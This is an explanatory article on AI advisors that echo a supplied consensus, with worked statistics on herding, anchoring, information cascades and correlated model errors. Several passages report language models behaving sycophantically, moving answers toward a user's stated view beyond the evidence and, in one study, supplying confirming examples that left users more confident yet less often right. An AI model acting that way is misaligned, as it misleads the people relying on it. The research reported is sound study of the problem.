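# When AI Advisors Echo a Supplied Consensus Instead of Judging Independently

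## What does it mean for an AI advisor to echo a consensus?

People ask large language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude for forecasts, valuations and second opinions. The request often includes what other people already think, such as an analyst's rating of a share, an average forecast, a market price or an earlier reviewer's verdict. A model can weigh that view against the other evidence or repeat it with small changes. Both can produce the same answer. To tell them apart, researchers have borrowed methods from older work on herding among financial analysts.

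In a hypothetical case, a company is about to report its quarterly earnings, and analysts expect $2.00 a share on average. A model given only the company's latest filing predicts $2.40. When the same model is given both the filing and the analysts' average, it predicts $2.05.

A *supplied estimate* is a number, rating or verdict from others that the model is given before it answers. Here it is the analysts' $2.00, which is also a *consensus* because it summarises several people's views. The *blind estimate* is the model's answer to the same question, from the same evidence, without the supplied estimate, and here it is $2.40. The two estimates were 40 cents apart and the model moved 35 cents toward the analysts' figure, so the weight on the supplied estimate is 0.35 / 0.40 = 0.875. A weight of 0 would mean the model didn't move, and a weight of 1 would mean it copied the supplied estimate.

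Someone who sees only the $2.05 cannot tell that the model changed its estimate, since a cautious reading of the filing alone might have produced the same number. Comparing it with the blind estimate reveals the change but leaves several possible explanations. The model may have disregarded the filing and returned the analysts' number with a token adjustment. It may have updated sensibly, since twenty people who follow the company for a living probably know things that a filing omits, and one reading of one document deserves little weight against them. Or it may have lowered its estimate merely because the number was in the prompt, in which case a random $2.00 would have had the same effect.

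The company's actual result also can't show whether the model copied the consensus or judged independently. If earnings come in at $2.04, a model that copied it can appear to have judged well. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue for judging a revision by the support available when the model answered, because credible evidence can point to a wrong answer and an unsupported assertion can happen to be true. To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter has to change something in the prompt and compare the answers, as the paired-prompt test does.

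### Copying, deferring and being pulled

*Echoing* means returning the supplied estimate, or one close to it, without using the other available evidence. If the filing had reported a collapse in sales and the model had still answered $2.05, that would be a strong sign of echoing. *Deference* means giving weight to the supplied estimate because it is likely to be accurate. Whether a weight of 0.875 is justified or excessive depends on how accurate the supplied estimate and the model's own estimate are, and on how correlated their errors are.

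Economists call this *herding*, a word they use in more than one sense. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, a review for the International Monetary Fund (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001), describes an investor who would have made an investment without knowing what others had decided, but drops it on learning that they declined. That definition includes sensible changes of mind, and the first reason the review gives for imitation is that others may know something about the return. It also mentions pay schemes that reward money managers for imitating, and a preference for conformity. For forecasts, a narrower definition is more useful, in which herding means reporting an answer closer to the consensus than one's own information and the consensus together justify. If the filing and the analysts' average together justify $2.15, a forecaster who moves further toward the average and reports $2.05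 has herded by ten cents.

*Anchoring* means being pulled towards a number that was merely mentioned, even when it carries no information. In the classic experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People gave higher estimates after seeing the number 65 than after seeing 10 (recounted in Valencia-Clavijo, 2025, *Anchors in the Machine*). Valencia-Clavijo gave language models a version in which the number comes from a roulette wheel. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, put a sentence mentioning a slot machine and a number before 100 factual questions, and compared the answers with those from a control prompt that had a row of X's instead of the number. In all four small models tested, low numbers pulled the answers down and high numbers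 pulled them up.

Larger models do not always behave this way. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) showed models the same numbers, labeled either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as figures from a reliable reference source. The score was the distance between a model's answers after a high and a low number, divided by the distance between the two numbers, on a logarithmic scale. With the random label, the answers of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 barely moved, while Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored about 0.95, close to copying. The low scores need careful interpretation, because a model that can already answer correctly can ignore any number. GPT-6.1 Sol answered so many questions correctly in a trial round that Jhang treated its anchoring results as descriptive only.

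How strongly a supplied number pulls on a model's estimate depends heavily on what other information the model has. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that the median pull on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B was exactly zero for general-knowledge questions. For invented quantities it was between 0.90 and 1.01, compared with roughly 0.49 for people. The paper concedes that using the number in the prompt as the estimate may be rational for an invented quantity, because there is no other information. The same could be true of the earnings model if it can get little information from the filing.

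*Sycophancy* is agreeing with the person one is talking to because agreement pleases. If the estimate comes from a user instead of the analysts, and the user writes only "I'm fairly sure it will be about $2.00", a drop from $2.40 to $2.05 looks worse, because the remark adds no information about the company. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) defines this kind of sycophancy as support for a claim that follows the user's apparent stance beyond any new evidence the user has supplied. On its scale, a score of 20 means that the model's expressed belief moves about a fifth as far as the user's. In August 2026, current flagship models scored from about zero (Claude Fable 5) to 28 (GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai) in conversation. Fable 5 scored 19 when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted.

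The condition about new evidence matters because, in an example from Botas and colleagues, a patient who changes their mind after hearing a doctor's diagnosis is not pandering to the doctor. *BASIL* (2025), a project to measure sycophancy against rational updating, raises the same difficulty for tests that only count changed answers, because the user's remark may contain valid evidence.

Sycophancy and deference are hard to distinguish in practice. Shapira and colleagues took questions that four leading models had answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a wrong option. The models followed the claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user. They followed the user more often than a neutral third party, so the user's identity had some effect. But the user's claim swayed them about as much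 when the prompt stated that only a private grader, not the user, would see the answer, which should have weakened any wish to please. Much of what looks like flattery may therefore be unwarranted deference to a source.

The analysts' average comes from people who study the company, unlike a slot-machine number or a bare opinion, so ignoring it would usually be a mistake. Moving towards it is not in itself an error for a model.

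### Agreement without echoing

If the blind estimate had been $2.02 instead of $2.40, an answer of $2.00 would be weak evidence of copying, because the model's estimate would already have been close to that figure. The model may have used the same sources as the analysts, such as the company's guidance for the coming quarter.

Bikhchandani and Sharma call the investors' version of this "spurious herding". For example, when interest rates rise suddenly, shares become less attractive and many investors sell at once without imitating each other. According to a 2015 discussion paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, researchers had interpreted clusters of similar trades as herding in empirical studies, although a common reaction to public announcements would look the same.

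The same problem arises with language models. Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, collected 8,868 analysts' reports on companies, each of which states in its first sentence whether the analyst is bullish, neutral or bearish. They asked models for their own rating with and without that sentence. GPT-5 matched the analyst 94.6% of the time with the rating and 87.4% without it, so most of the agreement did not depend on seeing the rating.

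Neither figure cleanly measures independent agreement. A model that always answered "bullish" would match about 72% of the analysts' ratings. Deleting the first sentence of each report hides the rating but leaves most of the analyst's reasoning, and presumably much of the optimism, in place. The difference of about seven points therefore measures the effect of one sentence, and the analyst's whole influence on the model could well be larger.

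Agreement is also weaker evidence when advisors rely on the same sources. If the company's guidance is misleading, the model and the analysts will both be wrong in the same direction, even though neither has copied the other. Statisticians use the term *error correlation* for the degree to which advisors are wrong in the same direction on the same questions.

### Prediction markets and the Brier score

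Many experiments on this subject use prediction markets instead of earnings forecasts. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if some event happens. If a contract pays $1 and costs 30 cents, the price implies a probability of roughly 30%. A trader who believes the true chance is 40% expects to gain 0.40 × $1.00 − $0.30 = $0.10 on each contract, so they buy, which pushes the price up. Such markets thus "aggregate information through trader incentives" (*Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, 2026). They give researchers a dated consensus on every question and, later, a definite outcome.

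The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 30% scores (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 if the event happens and (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. Answering 50% every time gives a score of 0.25.

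A forecaster that repeats the market price gets exactly the market's Brier score, which is often a good one. So a good score isn't evidence of independent judgment if the forecaster could see the price. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to research and forecast questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They hid the price from the model because a comparison with the price visible, they write, "measures price-copying, not forecasting".

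### How a consensus reaches a model

Hiding the price is harder than it sounds, because a consensus can reach a model through the prompt, through search or through training data.

A consensus supplied in the prompt is the easy case to test, because an experimenter can remove it. Even then, one has to check what the prompt contained. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to forecast earnings per share from real quarterly filings, either directly or as an adjustment to the analysts' average. For the direct forecasts that the paper places within the range of analysts' forecasts, the prompts also listed the analysts' mean and median, so these were not blind estimates.

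Keeping the consensus from a model is harder when it can search. A model that looks up news about the company will soon find an article that mentions the expected $2.00, even if nobody meant to supply it. Afifi and colleagues barred their model from prediction-market sites and known copies of them, but a newspaper story that quotes the odds might still get through. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) calls the related task of keeping later news from a model that forecasts past events "a surprisingly challenging problem".

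Training data is the hardest source of consensus to exclude, because a model may have absorbed the consensus, or the reported result itself, before anyone asked the question. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) cites work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which models reproduced past economic and financial figures almost word for word. Neither masking the details in the question nor instructing the models to respect the date prevented this. The usual remedy, which Afifi and colleagues used, is to ask only about events after the model's training. This rules out memory of the outcome but not of earlier opinion. A model trained in the spring may well have taken in what analysts then expected for the autumn, so even a blind estimate may reflect their forecasts.

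### What the user learns from an echo

An investor who already knows that analysts expect $2.00 asks a model for an estimate and gets $2.05. This would have been a second opinion supporting the analysts if the model had reached it from the filing alone. But the model gave the analysts' figure a weight of 0.875, so most of the apparent support comes from information the investor already had.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of an AI's advice to a particular person as *v*(A, H) − *v*(H). Here *v*(H) is the value, for making a decision, of what the person knows, and *v*(A, H) is the value of that knowledge and the AI's advice together. Both values assume that the information is put to its best use. A perfect copy of an excellent consensus is therefore worth a lot to someone who has never seen the consensus, but nothing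 to someone who has.

An AI's echo of a consensus can do harm if the person doesn't notice that it repeats information they already have. Amin and colleagues give the example of a physician who doesn't realize that an AI recommendation already incorporates key test results, and so counts those results twice. In their model, this error, called correlation neglect, can make decisions worse than they would have been without the AI, even though the AI's signal is informative. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) adds that more trust increases the damage when the AI is weak and its information is redundant. These mathematical results show that the harm is possible but don't measure how often it occurs. Experiments on people point the same way. *What's the Difference?* (2026) reviews research showing that people place confidence in a spurious consensus of redundant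 opinions, yet discount independent opinions that conflict with one another.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied a related problem. They asked 557 people to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6, with a chatbot that supplied further examples. The rule was that all the numbers were even. When the examples were random sets of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. When the chatbot was GPT-5.1 with no instructions about which examples to choose, 5.9% did, yet participants in this group still became more confident. Batista and Griffiths suggest that a chatbot tends to produce examples that fit the person's current guess. Someone who thinks the rule is "numbers going up by two" and receives 8-10-12 feels confirmed, even though the chatbot was unlikely to give an example that contradicted the guess.

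Their chatbot followed one person's guess, not a crowd's forecast, so the result does not apply directly here. But the investor is in a similar position. The $2.05 looks like support for the analysts, and the investor can't tell from it that the same model had estimated $2.40 from the filing alone.

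## When does following the consensus help, and when does it do harm?

The model in the earnings example moved from $2.40 to $2.05 after it saw the analysts' average of $2.00. Whether it moved too far depends on how accurate the two estimates usually are. Suppose the analysts' average typically misses the reported figure by 20 cents and the model's blind estimate by 30 cents. Suppose also that neither runs high or low on average, and that their errors are unrelated. The *variance* of each estimate's error is then its average squared error. In units of ten cents, this is 2² = 4 for the analysts and 3² = 9 for the model.

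### The best weight for one advisor

Let *k* be the weight that the model gives to its own view, which leaves 1 − *k* for the consensus. The variance of the blended estimate is then

9*k*² + 4(1 − *k*)².

The variance is 4 if the model copies the consensus (*k* = 0) and 9 if it ignores the consensus (*k* = 1). It is smallest where its slope, 18*k* − 8(1 − *k*), is zero, which gives *k* = 4/13, or about 0.31, and a variance of 2.77. The blend is more accurate than the consensus alone, even though the model is the worse forecaster, because unrelated errors partly cancel.

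With these weights, the model should have answered 4/13 × $2.40 + 9/13 × $2.00 = $2.12. It gave the analysts a weight of 0.875 instead of 0.69, so it herded by seven cents. The mistake did little harm, because the answer's variance was 3.20, still well below the variance of 4 from copying the consensus. Any weight on the model's own view between zero and 8/13 would have given a lower variance than the consensus alone.

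The assumption of unrelated errors is doubtful, since the model and the analysts may both rely on the company's guidance. Let *r* be the error correlation, and let *C* and *M* be the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the consensus's and the model's errors. The best weight on the model's own view becomes

*k* = (*C*² − *rCM*) / (*C*² + *M*² − 2*rCM*).

With *C* = 2 and *M* = 3, this is (4 − 6*r*) / (13 − 12*r*). The best weight falls from 0.31 at *r* = 0 to 0.14 at *r* = 0.5, and reaches zero at *r* = 2/3, the ratio of the two standard deviations. At that point, the model's error is the consensus's error plus extra noise, so its estimate adds no information to the analysts' consensus and exact copying is correct.

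When *r* is above 2/3, the best weight is negative. At *r* = 0.8 it is −0.24, which makes the best forecast $1.91, below the consensus, even though the model's estimate of $2.40 is above it. This is because the model exaggerates an error it shares with the analysts, so its deviation from them is a clue to which way they are wrong. Few people would know *r* well enough to act on this with a single advisor.

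### Ten advisors and one consensus

Now suppose ten advisors study the company, each with a blind variance of 9 and errors unrelated to the others'. An investor who averages their blind estimates gets a variance of 9/10 = 0.9.

If each advisor first sees the analysts' $2.00 and blends it in with the weights that are best for a lone advisor, each one's variance falls from 9 to 2.77. The average of the ten blends has a variance of

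(4/13)² × 0.9 + (9/13)² × 4 = 0.09 + 1.92 = 2.00.

Each advisor's error has fallen by more than two thirds, but the error of their average has more than doubled. Each of the ten answers contains 69% of the analysts' error, and averaging cannot reduce an error that all the answers share.

The consensus is still useful. An investor who received the ten blind estimates and the analysts' figure separately could give the analysts' figure 18% of the weight and get a variance of 0.73. The harm comes when each of the ten advisors gives the consensus a weight that would suit an investor with only one advisor.

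Whether following the consensus helps also depends on the number of advisors. With four, the average of the blends has a slightly lower variance (2.13) than the average of the blind estimates (2.25). With five or more, the blind average is better, because its variance approaches zero as advisors are added, whereas the variance of the blended average never falls below 1.92.

A standard formula expresses this loss as a number of forecasters. Suppose *n* forecasters each have error variance *V*, and any two of them have error correlation *r*. The variance of their average contains *n* terms of size *V* and *n*(*n* − 1) cross-terms of size *rV*, all divided by *n*², which comes to *V*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. An average of *m* unrelated forecasters would have variance *V*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of forecasters*:

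*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The ten blending advisors share 1.92 of their 2.77 variance, so *r* = 0.69 and they count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.69), or about 1.4, independent advisors. Dividing 2.77 by 1.4 gives the variance of their average, 2.00, apart from rounding. A thousand such advisors would also count as about 1.4. The formula measures how much averaging improves on the group's own members, not how good those members are.

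### Counting the consensus twice

An investor who already knows the analysts' figure of $2.00 asks one model for advice and receives the ideal blend, $2.12, which gives the analysts 9/13 of the weight. If the investor then averages the two figures, the result of $2.06 gives the analysts 11/13 of the weight. Its variance is 3.08, compared with 2.77 for adopting the advice unchanged.

The equal split caused part of the problem. If the model had given its blind estimate, splitting the difference would have produced 3.25, which is worse, because the less accurate source would have received half the weight.

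A more careful investor might weight the advice and the consensus by their accuracy but treat them as independent sources. The resulting variance is 2.98, slightly higher than with the advice alone, but the investor would calculate it as 1.64 and be far too confident. Amin and colleagues analysed this error, known as correlation neglect.

An advisor can prevent the problem by stating its weights, which lets the investor work out the advisor's own estimate. If the model says it gave the consensus a weight of 0.875, its own estimate must have been ($2.05 − 0.875 × $2.00) / 0.125 = $2.40. Without the stated weight, $2.05 could also come from an estimate of $2.20 and a weight of 0.75, or from $2.10 and a weight of 0.5. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2015) makes the same point about a crowd of forecasters and adds that the weights are more likely to be unknown. A stated weight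 helps less when it is high, because the division magnifies rounding. If the answer is rounded to the nearest cent, the $2.40 is uncertain by four cents either way, and if the model simply copies the consensus, the investor can't recover its own estimate at all.

### Information cascades

In many settings, people answer in turn, and the only consensus is what earlier people said. Two papers from 1992 showed that a group answering this way can fail to use nearly everything its members know, even if each of them reasons perfectly.

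Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, describes 100 people choosing between neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private hint, equally reliable for everyone. Ninety-nine hints favour B, but the person whose hint favours A happens to choose first.

The first person goes to A. The second has a hint for B but infers that the first person's hint favoured A. The two hints cancel out, leaving the 51% chance that A is better, so the second person rationally picks A. The third person knows that the second would have picked A with either hint, so the second choice carries no information. The third is therefore in the same position as the second and also picks A, as does everyone after. All 100 people eat at A, although their hints together make it practically certain that B is better.

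In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) calculate how often following the consensus goes wrong. In their simplest model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal that is right with probability *p*, and sees earlier people's choices but not their signals.

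1. The first person follows their own signal.
2. The second person does the same if it agrees with the first person's choice. If it disagrees, the evidence is balanced and they toss a coin.
3. If the first two made the same choice, the third person copies them whatever their own signal. The first choice certainly reflected a signal and the second probably did, which outweighs one signal to the contrary.
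4. The fourth person learns nothing from the third and is in the same position, as is everyone after that. This is an *informational cascade*.
5. If the first two made different choices, they cancel out and the third person starts afresh.

If each person's signal is right with probability *p*, then after two people the chance of a correct cascade is *p*(*p* + 1)/2, the chance of a wrong one is (2 − *p*)(1 − *p*)/2, and otherwise none has started. With signals that are right 70% of the time, that is 59.5% correct, 19.5% wrong and 21% undecided. A long enough queue settles on the right choice 75% of the time, five points better than one person acting alone. A majority vote among ten people who followed their own signals would be right about 90% of the time.

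Whether following the consensus helps or harms depends on what later people can observe. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their queue with one in which people see their predecessors' signals as well as their actions. Someone in that queue may still go along with the majority, but later people also see their signal, so a long enough run of contrary signals eventually changes the group's choice. Banerjee adds that people who don't yet know their place in the queue might all agree to keep the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. The first few would be worse off, but everyone behind them would benefit.

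Full cascades need coarse answers such as adopt or reject, and many of the verdicts that AI agents pass to one another take this form. Da and Huang note that forecasts in dollars and cents rarely produce full cascades, because even a small shift in a number reveals some of the forecaster's private view. A milder effect remains. In their model, each forecaster blends a private view with the average of all forecasts so far, which gives early views too much influence. If ten people forecast in turn and each gives that average half the weight, the first person's private view makes up 35% of the final consensus and the tenth person's makes up 5%. That consensus is about as accurate as the average of fewer than six independent forecasts.

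### The Estimize experiments

The best field evidence comes from Estimize, a website where anyone can forecast companies' earnings. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019), the published version of the 2015 paper, uses the site's activity logs and a later experiment run with the site's help. About a third of the users studied were financial professionals, and students were one of the largest other groups. Users forecast one after another. Each company's page shows the average forecast so far and the individual forecasts behind it, and the logs recorded which users had viewed that page for more than five seconds before forecasting.

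The first data set covers 38,115 forecasts for 2,147 earnings announcements between March 2012 and March 2015. For the same announcement, users who had looked at the page came about 0.7 cents closer to the reported figure than those who had not. But the consensus was 3.8 cents less accurate when everyone had looked than when nobody had, and its median error was only three cents. Da and Huang also split the forecasts for each announcement by whether the user had looked. The average forecast of the users who had not looked was closer in 59% of cases, even though that group more often had the worse individual forecasters.

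Both can be true because the squared error of an average always equals the average squared error of its members minus their *diversity*, the average squared distance between each forecast and the group's average. The ten blind advisors above have an individual error of 9 and a diversity of 8.1, so the error of their average is 0.9. After blending, their individual error falls to 2.77, but their diversity falls to 0.77, so the error of their average rises to 2.00. On Estimize, too, those who looked had smaller individual errors but lost more in diversity than they gained in individual accuracy.

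But users choose whether to look at the site's average and individual forecasts, and those who know little may look more. So in the second and third quarters of 2015, Da and Huang worked with the site to hide both from randomly selected users for randomly selected stocks. They paired each blind forecast with the one made closest in time, within 24 hours, by a user who saw the normal page, and kept the 103 announcements that had at least 15 pairs.

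The users who saw the normal page were again slightly more accurate individually, by about 0.2 cents, and their forecasts were 11% less spread out. The blind group's average was more accurate in 62 of the 103 cases, a result for which Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001. A fair coin would give 62 or more heads in 103 tosses about 2% of the time, so the evidence is good but weaker than the reported p-value suggests.

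After blind users submitted a forecast, they saw the full page and could revise it. In a pilot with 13 companies, the users whose forecasts the researchers analysed moved on average about 53% of the way from their blind forecast to the site's consensus. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten companies, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. Most of the differences were tiny. For Apple, the two averages missed by 7.44 and 7.45 cents. Across all 13 companies, both averages had a mean miss of 22.9 cents, because the revised average was almost three cents closer for the drug company Gilead.

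The experiment measured the effect of hiding only the crowd's own forecasts from users. The blind users could still see Wall Street's consensus, which was a sensible default for those who were uninformed.

Estimize found the results persuasive and in November 2015 began hiding other people's forecasts until a user had submitted one. For the same 1,641 stocks, its consensus beat Wall Street's 56.7% of the time before the experiments and 64.1% after the switch. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out that Wall Street's analysts had a worse year. The gain was also smallest, and not clearly distinguishable from chance, for stocks with more than 30 forecasts. The ten-advisor calculation would suggest a larger gain with more forecasts, but those advisors all followed one fixed outside number. Estimize users followed a running average of one another's forecasts, which becomes more accurate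 as forecasts accumulate.

*Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* describes a dispute over whether seeing other people's answers harms a crowd. Some researchers expect such information to ground people's guesses, and others expect it to cause herding. Both effects are mathematically possible. Shared information helps a small group, or one whose members know little, and hurts a large group whose members know different things.

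### Errors that models share from the start

In the calculation, the ten advisors' errors were unrelated before they saw the consensus. Language models' errors are usually related, so hiding the consensus from them helps less than calculated.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Spiro estimates that the three models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters, and the formula above gives 1.2.

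Part of that correlation is unavoidable. If two forecasters both correctly put the chance of rain at 30%, their errors are identical every day, because both forecasts are measured against the same weather. A high error correlation on yes-or-no questions therefore shows that averaging the models will gain little, but it doesn't prove that they share a bias.

Numerical estimates avoid this difficulty. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) repeatedly asked 15 small open models for rough estimates of quantities, collecting 2.5 million answers to 529 questions. Thirty answers from one model count as 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models would count as 1.65. Averaging the answers of thirty copies of one model reduced error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single copy.

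The members of each team then saw one another's answers and could revise their own. By the third round of answers, disagreement within teams of five had fallen by 93%, but the members' shared error was practically unchanged, so a user would have been wrong to take the growing agreement as confirmation. A software fault had garbled some of the numbers the models saw, but leaving out the affected teams did not change the result for teams of identical models. The models had at most 72 billion parameters and ran with extended reasoning switched off, so larger ones may behave differently.

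Similar patterns appear in tasks with fixed answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models acting as judges were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when unrelated errors would have produced less than one such case. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models are equivalent to 1.6 independent evaluations. This probably understates their independence, because the estimate is based on how often their answers agree, and competent models also agree when they are right.

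| Group | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 advisors who blended in one consensus (calculated above) | 0.69 | 1.4 |
| 3 older models, forecasting questions (Spiro) | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| 30 answers from one small model, rough estimates (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| 30 answers from different small models, same questions | 0.59 | 1.65 |
| 9 models as judges (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) | 0.39 | 2.2 |

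Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might hope. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.67 within families of vision-language models and 0.53 across them. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not distinguish error correlation within families from that across them. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a judge from Google's Gemma family and a large one from Alibaba's Qwen family made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.

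Better weights can recover some of what plain averaging loses. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models, without web access, about 254 questions from the prediction market Manifold. On the 94 questions that were resolved after all the models had been trained, their plain average had a Brier score of 0.313, which is worse than answering 50% every time. A simple statistical model that gave each language model a weight, fitted to earlier questions, scored 0.241. It gave larger weights, positive or negative, to models whose errors differed from the rest, largely regardless of their accuracy. Nine of the fifteen weights were negative, as we would expect from the formula for a single advisor when errors are highly correlated. Most of the improvement came from a small number of questions, so the exact weights are not very reliable.

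If many people consult models with similar errors, those errors could also spread to human forecasts. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts shifted towards the models' forecasts. But the models were often right, and once Spiro adjusted for the crowd's general movement towards the truth, the remaining effect was small and could have been due to chance. With so few questions, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed. The result also provides little evidence about less expert users, because Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled. They had much better Brier scores than the three models, so they had little reason to defer to the models.

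### When the user needs one answer

Deference is still reasonable in an advisor with a single client. An investor who has no other source and must act on one number is best served by the blend of the analysts' figure and the model's blind estimate. The blend has a variance of 2.77, compared with 4 for the analysts' figure and 9 for the blind estimate. A model that left out what it knew about the consensus to stay independent would give this investor a worse answer with no offsetting benefit. Someone who consults two or three models and knows nothing of the analysts is also best served by the blend. Similarly, Estimize users who cared only about their own accuracy were right to look at other people's forecasts.

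The blend does harm when the recipient already has the consensus or collects many answers that contain it. A model often can't determine whether either is true. An investor who asks for one forecast may act on it alone, or may average it with nine others and the figure on a Bloomberg screen. Giving both figures would cover either case, with $2.12 for the investor who acts on the answer alone and $2.40 for the one who pools it with other forecasts.

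## How do researchers detect herding among financial analysts?

In the earnings example, the model herded by seven cents. That was easy to calculate because the example included the model's blind estimate and the usual accuracy of both sources. For a real analyst, outsiders have only the published forecast, the consensus at the time and, later, the company's reported earnings. Economists have built tests that need only these three numbers, and two of the tests could also work on a language model.

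### Why analysts might not report what they think

Analysts' careers depend on how able they seem, which can give them a reason to publish something other than their best estimate. In David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein's 1990 model, able managers tend to agree because they all perceive something real, while poor managers see only noise. Agreeing with others therefore makes a manager look able, and a mistake that everyone makes does little harm to anyone's reputation. Brett Trueman applied a similar idea to analysts in 1994. Jegadeesh and Kim explain in *Do Analysts Herd?* (2007) that clients in Trueman's model pay for the ability they perceive, so weak analysts publish forecasts close to others' to pass for strong ones.

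The risk of losing their jobs may also lead analysts to herd. *Do German security analysts herd?* (Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues, 2008) cites a 2000 study by Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon, which found that inexperienced analysts suffered more than experienced ones for poor forecasts and for bold ones.

But an analyst can also gain by standing out. In a 1996 model by Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole, newcomers exaggerate their differences from everyone else to appear talented, then become reluctant to do so once they have a reputation. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004) shows that a contest with a single winner makes forecasts too different from one another, because an analyst who says what everyone else says cannot win alone. Brokers also earn commissions when clients trade, and a forecast that seems to contain a lot of news gives clients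 a reason to trade.

Theory therefore allows for distortion in either direction. Exaggeration of one's differences from the consensus is often called *anti-herding*.

### Why closeness to the consensus proves little

Several early studies found that forecasts cluster around the consensus and concluded that analysts herd. Jegadeesh and Kim object that the analysts may have read the same filings, which would make the herding spurious, or sensibly learned from each other's forecasts. Ivo Welch conceded a similar point about his 2000 finding that analysts tend to revise their recommendations towards the consensus.

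Distance from the consensus also depends on how much an analyst knows. Chen and Jiang (2005), in *Analysts’ Weighting of Private and Public Information*, distinguish the weight analysts should give their private view, *h*, from the weight they actually give it, *k*. An analyst herds if *k* is below *h* and exaggerates if *k* is above *h*. When the errors are unrelated, the earlier formula for the best weight reduces to *h* = *C*² / (*C*² + *M*²), where *C* and *M* are again the typical errors of the consensus and the private view. The published forecast typically lies *k*√(*C*² + *M*²) from the consensus.

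The distance between an analyst's forecasts and the consensus does not by itself show whether the analyst is herding. In an invented example, the consensus typically misses by 20 cents, and two analysts, Anna and Ben, each combine it with their own private estimates. Anna's private estimates typically miss by 60 cents, so the best weight for them is 0.10, but she gives them 0.20. Ben's typically miss by only 10 cents, so the best weight for them is 0.80, but he gives them 0.60. Anna is exaggerating and Ben is herding, yet their forecasts are almost equally far from the consensus. Hers typically lie 0.20 × √(20² + 60²) = 12.6 cents from it, and his lie 0.60 × √(20² + 10²) = 13.4 cents from it.

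Chen and Jiang found a similar pattern in real forecasts. More able analysts made forecasts further from the consensus, but they overweighted their private information less. This may also explain why studies disagree about experience. Some found that inexperienced analysts stay closer to the consensus, which looks like herding. In 2001, the economist Eric Zitzewitz accounted for differences in information and found that less experienced analysts exaggerate.

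### Counting overshoots

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, introduced a test that does not depend on how much an analyst knows. It is based on the assumption that an honest forecast is as likely to be too high as too low. This should hold even for forecasts above the consensus, because the analyst knew the consensus and could have allowed for it. An analyst who herds lowers those forecasts toward the consensus, so fewer than half of them turn out too high.

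Naujoks and colleagues, who used the same test, describe it in these steps:

1. Compare each forecast with the consensus of the day before, and leave out any forecast that exactly matched the reported earnings.
2. Among the forecasts above the consensus, find the share that exceeded the reported earnings.
3. Among the forecasts below the consensus, find the share that fell short of the reported earnings.
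4. Average the two shares. The result is called *S*.

An *S* of one half means no distortion, a lower *S* means herding, and a higher *S* means exaggeration. Suppose 40 of 100 forecasts above the consensus were too high, and 42 of 100 below it were too low. Then *S* = (0.40 + 0.42) / 2 = 0.41, which indicates herding. If all 200 forecasts were honest and independent, chance would produce a result this far from one half only about one time in a hundred.

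Averaging the two shares keeps surprises that affect every company from distorting the test. In an unexpectedly good year, perhaps only 30 of 100 honest forecasts above the consensus would be too high, while 70 of 100 below it would be too low. Either share alone would be misleading, but their average is still 0.50. Averaging also cancels the effects of general optimism among analysts and of cases where analysts and the database define earnings differently.

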